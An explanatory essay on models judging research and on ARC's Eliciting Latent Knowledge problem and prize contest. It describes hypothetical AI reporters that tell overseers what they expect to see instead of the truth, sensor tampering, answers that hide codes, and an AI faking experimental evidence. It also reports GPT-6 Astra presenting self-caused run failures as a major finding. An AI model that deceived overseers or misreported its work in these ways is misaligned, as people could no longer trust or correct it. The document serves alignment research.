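In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and repair definitions of 20 concepts. One copy of a model proposed counterexamples, another repaired the definition, and they repeated this for thousands of cycles. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples. A model acting as judge also rejected many, but accepted about twice as many as the experts did. With more rounds, the definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate.

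A forum that let models propose and approve objections to each other's definitions could therefore produce a lot of text without making progress. But the experts and the model agreed moderately well about individual counterexamples, so the model's judgement was somewhat informative. Some of the concepts never reached a stable definition, which may be due to the concepts as much as to the models.

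### Judging and choosing research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. A model wrote the proposals, all for empirical research, which is easier to judge than conceptual work. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree.

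Even after this selection, Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark only 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The human figure matters more for forums, because if experienced researchers disagree about nearly a quarter of the clearest cases, a vote on an ordinary proposal can't be very reliable. Baig and colleagues consider the discussion stage one of two design choices important for improving agreement, and forum voters usually skip it.

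Models do far better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight problems in AI research and let them design experiments one after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same score, though with a wide margin of error. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much. But the problems were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how well models choose what to study.

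Two other tests examined that choice more closely. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better political economy studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was a single comparison, with a human technique that had already succeeded.

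Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65 per cent of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

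In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newer ones named in the title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tasks are not philosophical, and a model that does worse than an employee can still be a helpful critic. But if models rated their own writing above better work by people, a forum that used them to rank posts might favour posts written by models. Its members would have no experiment or proof to show that the ranking was wrong.

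## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

Forum votes and AI judges are hard to trust on conceptual work because nobody can show that a judgement was wrong. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, published a conceptual problem together with a way to show that an answer fails. It then offered prizes for answers it couldn't easily refute. The contest drew 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem.

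### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has so many traps and other devices that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

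But a video can look good when the outcome is bad. Under some plans, a robber might take the diamond after putting a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the picture. This is latent knowledge, which is information the AI uses but people can't see. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from what the predictor has worked out.

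The obvious approach, training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, doesn't guarantee honest answers in harder cases, because two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
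|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber tampers clumsily with the camera and takes it | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| A robber tampers undetectably and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, but not the fourth. The two reporters agree on everything in the training data, so they get the same score. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

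Simulating a person could take the AI less computation than looking up the answer, and training might favour simulation for that reason. Looking up the answer could take a lot of computation because the predictor may not use human concepts. It might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". If its model of the world has ten trillion parts, the direct translator may need to check a great many of them to answer one question.

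### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single counterexample, however unlikely, means the builder needs a new strategy, unless the builder can argue that the situation is impossible or that the strategy would work after all.

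In one round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what really happened, so they can label cases that would mislead an observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no problem. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong.

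The breaker replies that training might produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter would score perfectly in training. But a more capable AI might later exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the reporter would miss it.

The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker answers that this might require much more computing than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to add only a little computing, because they fear that developers would otherwise not use it.

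"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define what it means for an AI to know something. It asks the breaker, who tries to show that a proposed strategy fails, for a case where the AI understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it clearly has the information to do better. An AI meets all three conditions if it predicts the video by working out that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake, and then reports that the diamond is safe. Borderline cases don't count against a strategy.

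People can therefore agree that a strategy has failed without agreeing on what knowledge is. This gives them part of the shared praxis Nielsen considered necessary. Proposals for corrigibility have no such agreed test of failure.

The drawback of this clarity is that the breaker can reject a strategy that would usually work. One contest entrant later objected that it would be more natural to rank strategies by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also value the game's speed, since they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one.

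They hoped to be much closer to a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand what makes the problem so difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

### A $20,000 proposal and how it failed

Sam Marks won one of the contest's largest prizes for proposing that a reporter's answers should be continuous, meaning they should change little when the world changes little. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains the idea with a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera and then steals the diamond. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in place.

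Suppose the robber raises the screen in one second on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. The camera takes 300 pictures a second, or one every 0.0033 seconds. On the ninth attempt, the screen takes 0.0039 seconds to go up, so the camera catches it moving. On the tenth, it takes 0.0020 seconds and can go up entirely between two pictures.

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the robber steals the diamond in both. The direct translator's answer both times is that the diamond is gone. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone after the ninth attempt but safe after the tenth, because a person watching the video would suddenly stop noticing the screen.

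The builder can penalise this jump. One way is to count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then divide the change in the reporter's answer by the change in the predictor's internal state. If the two states are 0.002 apart, the human simulator's penalty is 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500, while the direct translator's is zero. The builder can calculate the penalty without knowing the right answers, and so can use it even in cases people don't understand.

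The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to one of them changes the predictor's state only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes. For example, in two futures where a robber has already replaced the camera's picture, the diamond may be on the pedestal in one and not in the other.

| Two predicted futures, 0.002 apart | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Its penalty | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Its penalty |
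|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth and tenth attempts with the screen | No, no | 0 | No, yes | 500 |
| Camera already replaced, without and with a theft | Yes, no | 500 | Yes, yes | 0 |

In the second pair, the penalty falls on the honest reporter. If pairs like this are common enough, training will favour the human simulator.

The builder might respond by training the predictor to describe the world in a more continuous way. But it isn't clear that such a description always exists, and the world can change abruptly. A slightly harder push can send a ball over a hill instead of back down, so a few seconds later it is somewhere quite different. The centre had not found a version of the penalty that avoids these problems.

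### From 30 proposals to 197

The Alignment Research Center announced the contest in January 2022. A proposal could win a prize even if it didn't work. According to the centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample the centre had already described, so that defeating it required a new assumption about the world. An entry could win up to $50,000 if the idea was new to the centre and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

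The centre also gave $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people who had suggested strategies before the contest. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had already answered several early suggestions. One was to have another AI design an experiment that would reveal any tampering. But this AI could tamper with an untouched vault and present the result as evidence. The builder might therefore treat a vault as suspicious only if a short experiment reveals a problem.

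In the centre's reply, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering with a vault creates a deception that takes N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing it takes only 10 steps. But after 3,100 steps, exposing it takes 300, which is longer than tampering with an honest vault from scratch, so the vault with the most tampering would look safer than an untouched one.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the centre received 30 proposals from 25 people by 14 January and awarded $70,000 for the best of them. By the time the contest closed in mid-February, the centre had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. No entry received the full $50,000.

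A few families of ideas covered about 90 per cent of the entries. The table gives the main ones.

| Idea | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a dishonest reporter could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state | The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the videos match | Use the state like a random number to choose among stories that fit the video |
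| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | Hide a code in details that people can't check |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can use | The human simulator needs the whole predicted video | Work out what people will believe from less information than the truth requires |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The compression may discard what the reporter needs to predict people's beliefs | Simulate a person to decide what to keep |
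| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | The changes should have plausible effects | Detect the change and simulate what people would expect to follow from it |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter might need only small updates to stay honest | Add a human simulator when the predictor acquires a new way of predicting |

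The first idea earned only honourable mentions, because the centre had already described a world in which simulating a person is much easier than translating. The best versions of the others won prizes. The second was by far the most popular and accounted for more than half of the winning entries the centre listed.

Some entrants with proposals in this second family had tried to prevent codes by removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers. A reporter might still build a code from facts unrelated to the vault, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. You could forbid irrelevant questions, but if the camera footage may be false, even relevant facts are uncertain enough to carry a code. The centre had to make a more pessimistic assumption to reach this conclusion, so the idea qualified for a prize.

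Nearly all the counterexamples share the assumption that honesty can require arbitrarily more resources than imitation. The contest therefore showed how difficult the problem is under that assumption, but couldn't establish whether the assumption holds for real AI systems.

Judging the entries also took more discretion than judging a proof. The centre acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Entrants could often agree that a proposal failed, but they had to rely on the centre to decide which failures were interesting.

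### How much entrants saw of each other's work

Entrants shared their proposals with the centre in private documents. They could publish them after the contest, or earlier if the centre had already posted a counterexample. The centre summarised the main ideas and encouraged entrants to post their own proposals, but it never published the full set. While it ran, the contest was more like InnoCentive, where entries are private, than a Polymath project.

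Much discussion still took place in public. The LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, where the centre invited "dumb" questions, drew more than a hundred comments. One reader suggested training the reporter with a judge who is easy to fool, punishing it for any deception, and gradually moving to better judges, so that it might learn never to deceive anyone. Ajeya Cotra replied that it might instead go straight to simulating the best judge that people could provide. The reader offered a revised version and Cotra raised another objection, without either having to wait for a prize committee.

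An earlier comment also contributed to one of the retroactive prizes. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple said he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He asked the centre to give Viteri a quarter of the prize, based on the Shapley value. This method from game theory sets each person's share by averaging what they add over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

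If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because the idea needs Dalrymple. If he comes second, he raises the chance of the idea from 50 to 100 per cent. Averaging the two gains gives him 25 per cent of the $5,000 prize, or $1,250. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

Dalrymple looked forward to the other proposals being published, so that people could "continue to build on each others' ideas in the open". Another commenter asked where to read them. If the entries had been public from the start, fewer people might have submitted the same idea. But contestants might also have copied a promising entry and explored less, as Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers did.

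### New ideas, recruits and understanding

The centre reported that several submissions contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. At a high level, though, most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. As a search for new ideas, the contest had modest results for its size.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of the centre's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest instead existed mostly to find people the centre might hire. The centre had only two researchers at the time, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted to hire one or two more in early 2022, according to *ARC is hiring*.

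Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the first round and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He later joined the centre, and his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him as the centre's executive director. The contest may have helped, but he was not an unknown outsider, since he had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano had helped develop.

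The contest did reach some people with less experience. One recipient of a retroactive prize had been on LessWrong for only about a month, and said the award made them want to try harder. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, but his proposals would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board hadn't made him ineligible. He spent 20 to 30 hours on them, but most beginners would probably have needed more time, since he had discussed AI safety with Christiano at length.

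Participants' reviews suggest that many people learned how the centre works. One entrant recalled that the problem was a main topic of conversation among AI safety researchers in Berkeley in January and February 2022, and that people held weekend retreats about it. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite possibly more than 500, had engaged with it. A friend whom the entrant invited to Berkeley to work on the problem later became a research resident at Anthropic.

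The game's rules were clear enough for people to start playing, but the same reviewer heard many people ask how the problem fitted into a larger plan for alignment, and whether solving it would leave the hardest parts untouched. The reviewer also saw some merit in the worry that so many people focusing on the same problem had reduced independent thinking. Another reader gave up on the long report after a few pages.

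### Other alignment prizes

Christiano had helped run a contest before. In November 2017, he, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked on FairBot, launched the AI Alignment Prize for work on alignment in general. Their *Announcement* reported more than 40 entries in the first round and increased the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000.

The enthusiasm didn't last. Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the figures for all four rounds.

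| Round | Entries | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 |
| Second | 37 | 5 |
| Third | 12 | 2 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 |

The organisers named the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on their own time as obstacles. The number of entries may also have fallen because many people submitted work they had already been planning, and such work ran out.

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest received about twice as many entries in roughly six weeks as the earlier prize did in all four rounds. It paid more, but it also gave everyone the same problem, examples of failed answers and a simple way to begin. The alignment community had also grown by 2022, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the problem statement helped.

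The AI Alignment Awards, which began later in 2022, also set specific problems, including corrigibility. Organisers can set such a problem without first agreeing on a definition, but entrants then have to convince the judges that they are right about what a solution should look like and that they have found one.

### From training strategies to heuristic arguments

After the contest, some researchers questioned whether a perfect reporter would be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a post about joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that makes every sensor show what it would have shown if the AI had done nothing. A predictor could predict the video correctly by modeling that undisturbed vault, without working out where the diamond actually is. The direct translator would then faithfully report the contents of the modeled vault.

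The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores a similar possibility, that a predictor might be unable to tell a good outcome from tampered sensors even though it predicts both correctly. Such a predictor couldn't answer honestly "even if it wanted to". This possibility casts doubt on the original example's assumption that an AI good enough to predict the video must have the information people want.

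By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had turned from collecting training strategies to a more mathematical question. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about heuristic arguments, which give a reasonable estimate without proving it. You start by assuming that quantities are unrelated, then revise the estimate when somebody points out a connection. The centre called the paper's subject an open problem central to its approach.

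Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate how common twin primes are. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one value of n in 190. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about one in 127. Each revision makes sense even without a proof of the twin prime conjecture. The centre wanted general rules for arguments like this.

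Such rules might help with the vault. Suppose researchers had a heuristic argument that the predictor usually expects the camera to show a diamond because the diamond was there earlier and nobody moved it. If a new plan leads to the same video but that argument no longer explains it, they could reject the plan without understanding what had gone wrong. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. They wouldn't need to translate everything the predictor has worked out, but they would still have to find the arguments, and a harmless plan might also produce the video in an unusual way.

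Later titles in the Alignment Forum's list of the centre's posts concern estimating the chance of rare behaviour in neural networks, and in 2023 the centre offered prizes for problems about matrix completion, which means filling in missing entries in a table of numbers. These problems are much easier to state precisely than the original one. But the centre kept its original aim. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, last updated in January 2024, it still used the 2021 report to describe its theory team's overall agenda.

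MATS now describes the Alignment Research Center as working on the theoretical foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. The centre's staff page lists five full-time researchers. Other groups have worked on the problem experimentally. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, notes in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that researchers usually try to find out what a model knows by asking it in one way or another. Experimenters can test better methods on questions whose answers they already know, but this doesn't guarantee that a method will work on questions whose answers they don't know.

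As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a training strategy that would work in the worst case, or proved that such a strategy is impossible.
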